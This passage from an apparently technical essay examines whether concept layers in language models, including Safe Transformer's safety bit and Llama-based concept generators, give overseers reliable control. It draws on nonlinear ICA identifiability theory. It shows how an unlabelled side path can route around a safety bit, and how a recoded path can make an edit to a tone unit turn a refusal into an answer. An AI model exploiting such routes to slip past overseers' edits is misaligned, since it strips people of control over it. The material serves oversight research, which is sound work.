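The text generators that Sun and colleagues built from Llama3-8B have a more visible side path. The backbone's hidden state enters a concept layer, which has a unit for each label, and an unsupervised layer in parallel. A final linear layer computes the logits from both layers' outputs. There is no residual term, so the hidden state can reach the output only through these two layers. However, both layers come after the backbone, so attention moves information between tokens before it reaches either layer, as in Steerling-8B.

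Sun and colleagues recognised that the final layer might rely so heavily on the unsupervised layer that the concept units became irrelevant. A penalty in their training objective may add to this risk. It keeps the weights from the concept units to the vocabulary small and sparse, but there is no matching penalty on the weights from the unsupervised layer.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is adversarial training, in which two parts of a system are trained toward opposing goals. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer's output, while the unsupervised layer learns to produce outputs that make the classifier assign every concept the same probability, such as 25% for each of four news topics. They discard the classifier after training.

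To test whether the adversarial part helped, they trained models with and without it, then tried to steer each model by turning up the unit for a target concept. The model wrote 100 tokens, and they used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the target. The table gives the share of texts that matched, next to the share expected if the units had no effect.

| Dataset | Classes | No effect | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
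|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Sun and colleagues describe steerability without adversarial training as close to random, which is fair for the film reviews but too harsh for the two topic datasets, where the units already did at least twice as well as chance. Adversarial training still improved steerability greatly on all four datasets. It reduced fluency little except on the film reviews, where perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose from 59 to 116.

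Adversarial training changed the accuracy of the concept units by less than half a percentage point on every dataset. On DBpedia, the units of the model trained without it identified the topic correctly 99.3% of the time, but setting them produced the intended topic in only 21% of texts. Checking the units' readings against the labels could not have revealed this problem.

The steering test is easier than an overseer's task, though. The model starts from an empty prompt, so at first the unsupervised layer has no text from which to pick up a competing concept. An overseer who sets "request is harmful" to zero does so while the harmful request is still in the prompt, where the unsupervised layer can respond to it, and the ablation doesn't cover that case. The classifier is also linear, so the layer might still hold the concept in a form the classifier can't detect.

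The chatbot version uses different units for detection and steering, so its near-perfect detection accuracy is measured on units that nobody adjusts to control the reply. The bot could classify a query correctly and base its answer on something else.

### Safe Transformer and the route around the safety bit

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, put the labelled unit halfway through the network instead of at the end. They started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model that already refuses some harmful requests. They inserted a module that reads the states from the lower layers and sets a safety bit, s, to 1 if the request is safe and 0 if it isn't. The module also has unlabelled bits, u, which the designers meant to carry the content of the text. The upper layers receive s and u through an added attention block.

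In the first stage of training, the module learned to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. In the second, 9,000 ordinary instructions each appeared twice, once with s = 1 and a helpful reply and once with s = 0 and a refusal. The two copies are identical, so the upper layers can use only the bit s to determine which reply to give.

Feng and colleagues then tested the model on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill (that is, stop) a Python process.

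| Setting | Helps with safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed to "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed to "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The second row is evidence of a bypass. If the safety bit were the model's only source of information about safety, fixing it to "safe" for every prompt would make the model refuse safe and unsafe prompts equally often. Instead, the model refuses 39.0% of the unsafe prompts and at most 4.8% of the safe ones. In a set with equal numbers of each, the decision to help or refuse would carry about 0.14 bits of information about S, none of it from the safety bit.

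The content of the question can't have come through the unlabelled bits, u, either, because the system draws them at random, independently of the prompt, when the model is in use. Feng and colleagues tried ten random draws and got the same answer about the capital of France every time, while a request for three health tips produced nine different replies. So u affects style and wording, and the content of the question must reach the answer some other way.

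That route is most likely a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output so that information can pass through unchanged. Feng and colleagues don't describe one in the added block, but transformer blocks normally have them. The block's attention can only retrieve information about s and u, and one fixed bit plus some random ones could hardly convey a question about France. If the lower layers' states pass straight to the upper layers, any information they encode about harm passes with them.

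Feng and colleagues interpret the same row as confirmation that training preserved the original model's alignment when the bit indicates a safe request. The numbers are within three percentage points of the original model's, which supports this interpretation. Preserving that alignment is also sensible, because the model can still refuse some harmful requests if the bit is wrong or someone tampers with it. But the result conflicts with their description of the bit as the sole factor controlling whether the model helps or refuses, because the old refusal mechanism still works independently of the bit.

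In effect, the model refuses if the bit is set to "unsafe" or if the old mechanism triggers a refusal, so editing the bit can reliably cause a refusal but can't reliably prevent one. Setting it to "unsafe" produced a refusal every time, which is enough for an overseer who only wants to be able to stop the model. Reading the bit doesn't explain every refusal, since the model refused 78 of the 200 unsafe prompts while its safety bit was set to "safe".

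In the last row of the table, the model helps with only 32.8% of the safe prompts when the module sets the bit itself, because the module reacts to words like "kill". Without the bit's influence, the old mechanism lets 95.2% of them through. So on most of these prompts, the bit doesn't match how the rest of the network treats them.

The second stage of training did not train the upper layers to ignore the old signal. All of its prompts were ordinary instructions, so S hardly varied, and a network that used the lower layers' information about harm would have had about the same loss as one that ignored it. Feng and colleagues also kept the lower layers frozen and made only small adjustments to the upper ones. Training the old mechanism away would have required a dataset of harmful answers, with harmful requests paired with s = 1 and helpful replies.

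## Why labels do not determine what the side path carries

Different training prompts might have broken the tie that let Safe Transformer keep its old refusal mechanism, but other ties remain no matter how many labelled examples you collect. Statisticians have known about them since the 1950s from a problem now called nonlinear independent component analysis, or nonlinear ICA.

### Recovering hidden causes from mixtures

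Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and you want to separate their voices using only the recordings. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, so x = Az, where x holds the recordings, A holds the weights and z holds the voices. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this linear problem has a unique solution, up to the order and scale of the voices, if the voices are independent and don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Gaussian voices can't be separated from the recordings alone because two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation.

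In nonlinear ICA, the hidden variables z are still independent, but you observe only x = m(z), where m is unknown and can be any smooth, invertible function. For a text, you might hope that z consists of topic, tone and harmfulness, and that enough text would reveal all three without labels.

Georges Darmois found the obstacle in 1952. To see how his construction works, take the heights and weights of many adults. Keep each person's height, but replace the weight with that person's percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the percentile is independent of height even though weight is not. With x₁ for height and x₂ for weight, the new variable is

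u(a, b) = P(x₂ < b | x₁ = a)

which is the share of people of height a who weigh less than b. You can work out the weight from the height and the percentile, so this pair describes the data completely and its members are independent. But weight and the percentile of height among people of that weight do so equally well. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an absurd case, because independence alone would let you treat any observed variable as one of the hidden causes.

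The construction can also start from a mixture of the true causes, z₁ and z₂, which we assume are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first new variable is the percentile of their sum, and the second is the percentile of z₁ among all cases with the same sum. These two variables have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂.

If z is (0.2, 0.6), the sum is 0.8, and 32% of cases have a smaller sum. For that sum, z₁ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so 0.2 is a quarter of the way along that range. The rival description of this case is (0.32, 0.25). If only z₁ changes, from 0.2 to 0.4, the rival description becomes (0.50, 0.40), so both of its numbers change. You can't tell from any sample of x, however large, which description is true, because a suitable mixing function turns either one into the same data.

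Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions exist unless you restrict the mixing function, and they showed how to construct families of them. They also found that the solution is unique up to a rotation if there are only two variables, the mapping preserves angles, and some further assumptions hold. The mapping from harmfulness and tone to English text is unlikely to preserve angles. Later work has had more success with data whose distribution shifts with an observed auxiliary variable, such as a time index.

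### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Machine learning researchers had the same problem when they tried to train networks to find "disentangled" representations, in which each unit follows one factor of the input, such as an object's position or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible in general without labels or further assumptions. For any two or more independent hidden variables z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The map that takes (0.2, 0.6) to (0.32, 0.25) is one of these functions. A method that is given only x cannot distinguish the two sets of variables, so any representation it finds must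 be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. They used seven datasets of simple images, six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random seeds. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the input from them. The researchers knew the true factors of the images, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

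The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. A setting that had scored well on another dataset and measure did at least as well as a random choice in 54.9% of trials, hardly better than chance.

A concept layer does have labels. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) take the theorem as proof that unlabelled training can't guarantee that a model's units match the properties people have in mind, so they use concept labels. Their model also has unlabelled "opaque" factors, but these only help reconstruct the input and never reach the output. In a language model, the unlabelled part has to reach the output, and the labels don't directly constrain it.

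### Recoding the side path

Suppose that labelling has gone perfectly and every concept unit matches its label. Let φ be any rule that recodes the side path using the concept activations and that you can undo, so that you can work out R if you know Ĉ and R′ = φ(Ĉ, R). The side-path predictor can compute R′ instead of R, because it sees the same input as the concept predictor. The output half can then undo the recoding before doing what it did before:

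f′(Ĉ, R′) = f(Ĉ, φ⁻¹(Ĉ, R′))

where φ⁻¹ turns R′ back into R for the given activations.

The recoded model has the same concept activations and output as the original on every input, so the two models have the same concept loss and task loss on every dataset. Adding more labelled examples, or new kinds of examples, only adds equal terms to both models' losses.

Suppose the concept C is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the side path R is a standard normal variable independent of C. Replacing R with R′ = R + C raises the mutual information between the side path and the concept from zero to about 0.49 bits without changing the losses. Guessing C from the sign of R′ is then right 84% of the time. Adding 3C instead of C would raise that accuracy to 99.9%.

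This can happen even when the output half of the model is very simple. If the original model computes Y = Ĉ + R, the recoded one can compute Y = R′, which gives the concept unit no weight. Overwriting the unit from +1 to −1 then lowers the output by 2 in the original model and has no effect in the recoded one. The two models score identically on everything measured during training, but an overseer could use the concept unit to control only the original.

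In Steerling-8B, the residual ε automatically offsets any change in a labelled concept's vector. Without techniques such as residual dropout, the language modelling loss would therefore not depend on the concept vectors.

Recoding leaves the no-surplus condition intact. Once you know Ĉ, you can work out R from R′ and R′ from R, so the two add the same amount of information about any variable S:

I(R′;S | Ĉ) = I(R;S | Ĉ)

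If the original has a reading guarantee through the no-surplus condition, every recoded version has one too. A guarantee that rests on the absence or no-effect condition can be lost in recoding, as the shift by C shows. But the losses don't enforce the no-surplus condition either, because the side path could carry an extra number that reveals S and doesn't affect the output of f.

All of this assumes that the network is flexible enough to recode R and undo the recoding. An output half that computes a weighted sum can undo a shift by subtracting the concept, but it generally can't undo a recoding that multiplies R by the concept.

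### Flipping the sign

Requiring R to be independent of the labelled concepts, for instance by adding a penalty to the training objective, rules out the shift to R + C but leaves many other recodings possible.

Let C be +1 for a formal request and −1 for an informal one. Nobody has labelled harmfulness. Suppose R measures how harmful a request is, is positive for harmful requests, and is independent of tone and symmetric around zero. The plain model has the side path R and refuses whenever R is positive. The flipped model has the side path R′ = C·R and refuses whenever C·R′ is positive. Since C·C = 1, C·R′ equals R, so the two models refuse exactly the same requests.

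R′ equals R for formal requests and −R for informal ones. R has a symmetric distribution, so R′ has the same distribution for both kinds of request and is independent of tone. A penalty on statistical dependence between the side path and tone would therefore treat R and R′ alike.

For a formal, dangerous request with R = 0.8, both side paths hold 0.8 and both models refuse. Suppose an overseer then overwrites the tone unit with "informal" and leaves the side path unchanged. The plain model still refuses, but the flipped model computes −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 and answers the request because the result is negative.

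Multiplying variables that are +1 or −1 is the same operation as exclusive-or, so the flipped model has the same structure as the earlier exclusive-or case. But here a model without the fault has the same losses and the same degree of independence, so a training objective built from these terms can't favour it over the flipped model. Even when a concept has a perfect label, its absence from the side path doesn't imply that the side path has no effect.

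Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, describe the same ambiguity in causal models, which people use to answer questions such as whether a patient would have recovered without a drug. In their example, T is a fair coin and U is a hidden number spread evenly between 0 and 1. When T is 1, the outcome Y equals U. When T is 0, Y could equal either U − 1 or −U. Both rules fit the data perfectly because both give outcomes spread evenly between −1 and 0. Suppose you observe T = 0 and Y = −0.3 and want to know what Y would have been if T had been 1. Under the U − 1 rule, U must be 0.7, so the answer is 0.7. Under the −U rule, the answer is 0.3.

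They also worked out which recodings are harmless. Suppose the hidden variable and the outcome determine each other once you know T. Then every such question has a single answer if and only if all well-fitting models recover the same hidden variable, up to a recoding that doesn't depend on T. For a side path, this suggests that recoding R as R′ = φ(R) is harmless, since it amounts to a change of units. A recoding that depends on C can change what an edit does.

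If the hidden variable is a single number and the outcome always rises with it, whatever the value of T, every well-fitting model of that kind gives the same answers, so the data are enough to determine them. The flipped model doesn't meet this condition because, for informal requests, a higher R′ makes refusal less likely. But the side path in a language model usually holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman proved that with just two, the data no longer determine the answers.

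Their proof uses the same rotation that causes problems for linear ICA. Suppose a side path holds two independent standard normal numbers, one for how dangerous the request is and one for how long an answer the user wants. Suppose also that the pair is rotated by a quarter turn only when the request is informal, which swaps the two numbers and flips the sign of one. The pair's distribution stays the same, and f can use the tone unit to tell when to undo the rotation. If someone edits the tone unit, f either fails to undo the rotation or rotates a pair that was never rotated. Whether the model refuses then depends on how long an answer the user wants.

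Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that the gap between independence and control also appears in practice. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied features of two small models using more than 380,000 generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Many of the features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, but steering with the feature that best matched a concept often changed the others too. These models had no trained concept layer, so the result doesn't measure a side path, but it shows that low correlations don't guarantee that an edit to one concept will leave the others unchanged.

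One way to avoid the problem is to change the edit instead of the side path. In the shifted model, with R′ = R + C, an edit that also moves R′ by the change in C gives the same output as editing the original. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes this approach. Its side path is meant to depend on the concepts to some extent, because the model uses the statistical relationship between them to update the side path after an edit. If the two were independent, an edit would barely change the side path. Independence therefore hinders this design, although it looks like a safety property when the side path stays fixed. The correct update also depends on the recoding. The plain model needs no update, while the flipped model has to change the sign of R′, and you can't tell from the losses which model you have.

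### What you can check in a trained network

These results concern what the training objective can determine. They don't imply that a trained network's side path is impossible to inspect.

An example from Hyvärinen and colleagues helps separate the two claims. A computer program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. You can't learn from any number of tosses whether the program uses μ = 1 and σ = 2 or μ = 10 and σ = 20, but if you have the program, you can read both values in it.

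The builder of a concept layer is like someone who has the program, because every trained network has one particular R and the builder can record it. In the shifted model, a simple classifier trained on R and the tone labels would reach 84% accuracy, revealing the dependence. In the flipped model, the same classifier would do no better than chance, but overwriting the tone unit on a few dangerous requests would make the refusals disappear.

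Inspection has to start again with each network, because one training run can produce the plain model and the next may not, even with the same data and the same final loss. Inspection also requires something to check against, such as test labels for S or a second input that shows what an edit should have done.

### Whether training avoids the bad solutions

A practitioner might reply that training doesn't choose at random among all the solutions with equal loss. A side path that computes C·R has to work out the tone, multiply by it, and rely on f to undo the multiplication, and these extra steps don't lower the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so it's not obvious why it would produce such a path. Locatello and colleagues accept the general point, writing that their theorem doesn't make the task impossible in practice,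 since real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the solution with the true factors.

This argument is reasonable against pointless recodings like the flip. It is much weaker against R + C because the concept helps with the task, so training reinforces any part of the network that supplies it.

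The side path can carry part of a labelled concept even when the concept unit predicts it perfectly. For example, let the target be C + U, where C is a labelled concept and U is an unlabelled factor, independent of each other and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The concept unit's value Ĉ always equals C, the side path is R = aC + bU, and the output is Y = wĈ + R. Training adjusts a, b and w to reduce the squared error. The output depends on w and a only through their sum, so gradient descent with a single step size changes both by the same amount at every step. If all the weights start at zero, w and a both end at one half. The loss is then zero, but overwriting the unit from +1 to −1 lowers the output by only 1, while the same change in C would lower the target by 2.

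So training leads to one particular solution here, in which half of the concept's contribution goes through the side path. In a real network, the split would depend on how quickly each route comes to carry the concept. The heavy reliance on side paths that Debot and Marra found is consistent with this.

Builders can also encourage the model to use its concepts when it can. Kalampalikis and colleagues do this by switching off the entire side path at random during training. This breaks the tie between Y = Ĉ + R and Y = R′, because the recoded version can't predict Y when the side path is off. But if switching off the side path means setting R to zero, the plain and flipped models stay tied, because C·R is then zero too.

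Even if training consistently favors one rule, that rule may be wrong. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained a generative model built to answer "what if" questions on data from each of the two rules in Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's example, with an extra variable added to the chain. Averaged over five runs, its typical error was 0.158 when the data came from the U − 1 rule and 0.583 when they came from the −U rule. When the same ambiguity occurred at two points in the chain, the errors were 0.147 and 1.037. The model consistently learned the U − 1 rule, so its answers were good only when that rule was true, and a test on that rule alone would have made it look reliable.

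In other settings, the preference isn't stable. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can find very different concepts. The same edit to a concept then changes the underlying network in different ways. Neither this result nor the one from Locatello and colleagues involves a supervised concept layer, where labels should make at least the labelled units more consistent. But both are reasons not to assume that the unlabelled part will be the same after each training run.

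Before relying on a training preference, an overseer would want to know how much the objective leaves open, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to estimate this. They train one model, then train a second to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first as much as possible about the effects of interventions. In an example where theory guarantees a unique answer, the fit got worse as soon as they required any disagreement. In an example without that guarantee, the second model could disagree by about as much as a typical intervention changes the outcome before its fit got worse. An overseer could run the same search on a concept layer by keeping both losses fixed and looking for a side path that responds differently to edits. If the search finds one, any guarantee about edits depends on training not having chosen that path.

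The overseer would then need evidence about the training procedure itself. Poinsot and colleagues' experiment suggests that getting it would require building datasets in which the correct effect of every edit is known, including both cases where the tempting solution is wrong and cases where it is right, and training on each dataset with many random seeds. The networks and data would also have to resemble those in actual use closely enough for the results to apply. Good results from one stage of training might not hold after the next, as the effect of instruction tuning on Steerling-8B's concept overlap suggests.

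## What varied labels and structural assumptions can identify

A builder can rule out some recodings of the side path before training, either by using data in which the hidden variables' distribution shifts in many known ways or by assuming something about how those variables combine to produce the text. Theorems support both approaches, but most cover only the variables that the known shifts affect, and a side path mostly carries the others.

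### How an auxiliary variable separates hidden variables

Suppose two hidden variables of a text, its urgency and how technical it is, are independent standard normal variables. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees doesn't change its distribution, so you can't tell from the texts alone which pair is the true one. Suppose you also know which of two websites each text came from, and that urgency has a variance of 4 on the second site. The rotated variables are still independent on the first site, but on the second their correlation is 0.6. If you assume that the true variables are independent within each site, you can discard the rotated pair.

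The website is an auxiliary variable, u, an extra observed quantity that shifts the distribution of the hidden variables. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that such a variable can make nonlinear ICA identifiable. It could be a time index, the earlier part of a series or a class label. They assume that each hidden variable depends on u and that the hidden variables are independent of each other given u. Their method trains a network to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with a shuffled u. With unlimited data and enough variation in u, the network's hidden units recover each variable separately, up to an invertible function.

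Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use a more specific model, which makes the requirements easier to count. The input is x = m(z) plus noise, where m is the unknown mixing function, and the n hidden variables follow

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) )

Each hidden variable has k statistics, written T, and u changes the variable's distribution through the parameters λ. Q doesn't depend on u, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, a normal variable whose mean μ and variance v both change with u has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and parameters μ/v and −1/(2v).

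The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u for which the matrix

L = ( λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) )

is invertible. Each column lists the changes in all nk parameters when u moves from the baseline u₀ to another value. The matrix is invertible if no column is a weighted sum of the others.

To see why this is enough, suppose two models give the same distribution of x for every value of u. Let z and z̃ be the hidden variables they assign to the same input.

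1. Remove the noise. If the two distributions match after adding the same noise, they matched before it, under a mild condition on the noise.
2. Take logarithms. Each side is now a sum of terms that depend only on x, terms that depend only on u, and products of T and λ.
3. Subtract the equation for u₀ from the equations for the other values. The terms that depend only on x cancel, including the complicated one for how the mixing function stretches space.
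4. Write the remaining nk equations as LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b, and multiply by the inverse of Lᵀ.

This gives T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c, so the two models' statistics can differ only by a linear map and a constant shift. If k is at least 2 and the mixing function is smooth enough, a further argument using derivatives shows that each variable in z̃ depends on just one variable in z. The models then agree on the individual variables, up to their order and a function applied to each.

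An exception arises when the hidden variables are normally distributed and the label u changes only their means. The variables can then remain mixed by a rotation, however many values u takes.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five hidden variables and 40 time segments, using the segment number as u. The recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three similar models without u failed to recover them.

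### Ten hidden variables and five labels

Suppose a text has ten normally distributed hidden variables, and u can change the mean and variance of each. That gives 20 parameters, so the theorem requires 21 values of u. The more general theorem from Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner requires 2n + 1 values, which is also 21 when n = 10.

A single yes/no label, such as "harmful", gives two values, and five such labels give 32 combinations. Even if that is enough, L must also be invertible, which depends on how many independent directions the differences in λ cover.

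| Labels used as u | Values of u | Differences from baseline | Directions covered, at most | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Five labels whose effects on λ add up | 32 | 31 | 5 | 20 |
| Five labels that shift only three variables | 32 | 31 | 6 | 20 |
| Five labels that interact and shift all ten variables | 32 | 31 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, each label changes λ by the same amount, whatever the other labels are. Every difference in λ is then a sum of at most five fixed vectors, so the other label combinations add nothing new. You would need at least 20 labels of this kind.

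In the third row, the labels may interact in any way, but seven variables never shift. As a result, 14 of the 20 entries in every difference are zero, so any matrix L built from these differences is singular.

The three variables that do shift may still be recoverable. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes that most earlier theorems gave no guarantee for any subset of the variables if even one variable did not depend on u. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can still be identified when u acts on each hidden variable through one linear statistic. If the labels shift the variables in every direction, the data determine all the variables up to an invertible linear map and a constant. If some directions never shift, and the shifted directions are the same in every candidate model, the data still determine the part along the shifted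 directions, up to the same kind of map. The recoding can be arbitrary in the other directions.

In the ten-variable example, subtracting the baseline gives six independent equations for the six statistics of the shifted variables. These equations are enough to recover the three shifted variables if you know that only three shift, but they don't constrain the other seven.

Yi and colleagues also consider label combinations missing from the data. In general, two models that agree on the observed combinations can disagree on the missing ones, because a model can change its behaviour on a new combination without affecting its fit to the old ones. But if each label contributes its own term to the log-density of the hidden variables, with no interactions, then the combination with no labels and the five with a single label determine the other 26. If pairs of labels can interact, you also need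 the ten combinations with two labels, for a total of 16. This could help with rare combinations, such as harmful requests in formal Welsh. However, the result covers only the distribution of inputs for each combination, so the seven remaining variables are as ambiguous as before.

### The variables that no label shifts

A side path exists to carry what the labels leave out. In the example, it would carry the seven variables that never shift.

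Suppose urgency and technicality are two of the seven, and z₁ is one of the three variables that the labels shift. A rival model can rotate the pair (urgency, technicality) by an angle of z₁ radians, like the earlier rotation that depended on tone. The rotated pair is independent of z₁ and of every label, so the rival fits the data as well as the plain model for all 32 combinations. Adding more labels that shift only the first three variables wouldn't change this. If an overseer edits a concept unit for z₁, the rival mixes up urgency and technicality, while the plain model still represents both correctly.

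*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves a general version of this result. After the data have identified one block of variables, the remaining variables can still absorb information from that block without changing the observations. The rotation shows that requiring the remaining variables to be independent of the block isn't enough to prevent this.

*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion by adding an assumption about the data. Under that assumption, the unshifted variables can be recovered as a block, with nothing from the shifted ones mixed in. The rotated model produces exactly the same data as the plain one, so any assumption that gives this guarantee has to exclude the rotation. A builder who relies on the theorem needs a reason to believe that assumption.

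*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) removes the need for 2n + 1 classes by using the pattern of links between classes and concepts. Its method can recover every concept that depends on the class if the classes differ enough in which concepts they involve. Concepts that are independent of the class have no such links, so recovering them requires a further structural condition.

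Another approach is to find a u that shifts more of the hidden variables. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) describes how the shifted variables can be recovered first as a group and then individually as data from more distributions arrive. For text, u could include the date, the website or the author, none of which requires concept annotations. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with two statistics each would need 8,193 values of u, and the web has far more sites than that.

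It is easy to find enough sites, but they would also have to differ in how they shift each variable, including any safety-relevant one. If people who plan burglaries and people who have lost their keys post on the same sites in the same proportions, the website gives no information that separates the safety-relevant variable from the rest. Khemakhem and colleagues show that L is invertible with probability one if the parameters vary randomly and independently, but website effects need not vary that way.

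### Whether concept labels can serve as the auxiliary variable

Annotators usually decide on a label by reading the text, which conflicts with the assumption that the hidden variables are independent once you know u. Suppose two independent coin flips determine whether a request is dangerous and whether its author is malicious, and the label "harmful" applies exactly when both are true. Among requests without the label, a dangerous request can't come from a malicious author, so the two variables are dependent once you know the label.

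Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give a similar example with u equal to one of the observed variables. They add that a quantity computed from x can't make the hidden variables identifiable, because anyone could compute it from unlabelled data, and that would contradict Darmois's result. So u has to contain information that x lacks. Labels that a neural network assigns by reading the text, like those for Steerling-8B, contain no such information. They can still be used to train the units they name, but they can't serve as u in the theorem to separate the remaining variables.

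A record of what happened after the request would be a better candidate, such as whether the user later reported being locked out. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) allows hidden variables to depend on each other, provided that u acts on each one separately. That would cover topics and tones that tend to occur together, but not the harmfulness label above, because the dependence it creates changes with the label's value.

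The theorem also assumes a continuous x, but text is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result extended to discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. They say their simulations still strongly suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case.

The training objective also matters, because the theorem applies to models that match the entire distribution of x for each value of u, whereas a concept loss only trains a network to predict labels. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data in which one observed variable was enough to tell the time segments apart. An older method that learns by classifying segments did so accurately in that data without separating the hidden variables. A concept layer could similarly predict every label correctly without separating the variables behind them.

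### Assuming sparse dependence

Structural assumptions restrict the mixing function instead of requiring more labels. Squires and Ravikumar describe how they work together with assumptions about the hidden variables. If two models produce the same data, and the mixing loses no information, a recoding connects their hidden variables. This recoding must be compatible with both kinds of assumption. The rotation by z₁ is compatible with independent normal variables but not with linear mixing, because undoing it requires sines and cosines of z₁.

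Their framework covers unlabelled data and leaves weak supervision, including auxiliary variables, to later work. Yi and colleagues extend it by requiring the same recoding to work for every observed value of u, so each new value can rule out more recodings.

One such assumption is that each observed variable depends on only a few hidden ones. Suppose that x₁ depends on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₁ and z₃, and x₃ on z₂ and z₃. Then x₁ and x₂ share only z₁, x₁ and x₃ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that a pattern like this can identify independent hidden variables individually, without any auxiliary variable. Mixing two hidden variables usually adds dependencies, so you choose the model with the fewest dependencies among those that fit the data.

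This assumption is hard to defend for the words of a text. Tone, language and topic can each affect almost every word, and the word in the fifth position depends on different things in different sentences. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2022), Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues instead assume sparsity in how hidden variables depend on their own past values or on an action. That seems more plausible for a conversation, where the topic often changes from one message to the next while the language stays the same.

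*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* combines the two approaches and may be the most relevant result for a side path. Its theorem allows some hidden variables to depend on each other in any way, as long as they also depend on u. If the others are independent and have sparse links to the observations, the theorem recovers each of them individually. In the ten-variable example, labels would account for the three shifted variables and sparsity would identify the other seven. The guarantee for the side path would then depend on sparsity, the assumption that is doubtful for text.

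### Causal minimality

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply sparsity to the links between concepts rather than those between concepts and words. They start from causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, which here means the one with the fewest links.

Their theory describes the concepts in an image as a hierarchy, from whole objects down to details, with the caption as the auxiliary variable. The proof goes down the hierarchy one level at a time. Each part of the caption shifts some of the top-level concepts, which identifies them as a group. The intersections of these groups isolate single concepts. The recovered concepts then serve as the auxiliary variable for the next level.

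The proof needs three main assumptions. The image must contain full information about the concepts, each concept must vary enough to affect the ones below it in distinguishable ways, and each must have a set of links that no other concept shares. If knights and horses always appear together, for example, the model can only learn them as one concept. Under these assumptions, and provided that the caption's influence reaches everything through the hierarchy, every concept can be identified individually, including those that nobody has labelled.

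Kong and colleagues tested the idea on image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders at three stages of image generation, linked the features into a graph, and suppressed those related to nudity. On one set of prompts designed to provoke nude images, a detector's rate of finding nudity fell from 98.7% to 0.66%. On another set, it fell from 69.7% to 2.11%, although several rival methods did better.

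The tests show that the features are useful for control, but they don't check the theorem's assumptions, and methods not based on the theory performed about as well on some prompts. The setting is also easier than an overseer's, because an image generator has a caption separate from the image. A language model's input is the text itself, and a person who wants harmful advice doesn't supply an independent description of the request.

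### Additive decoders

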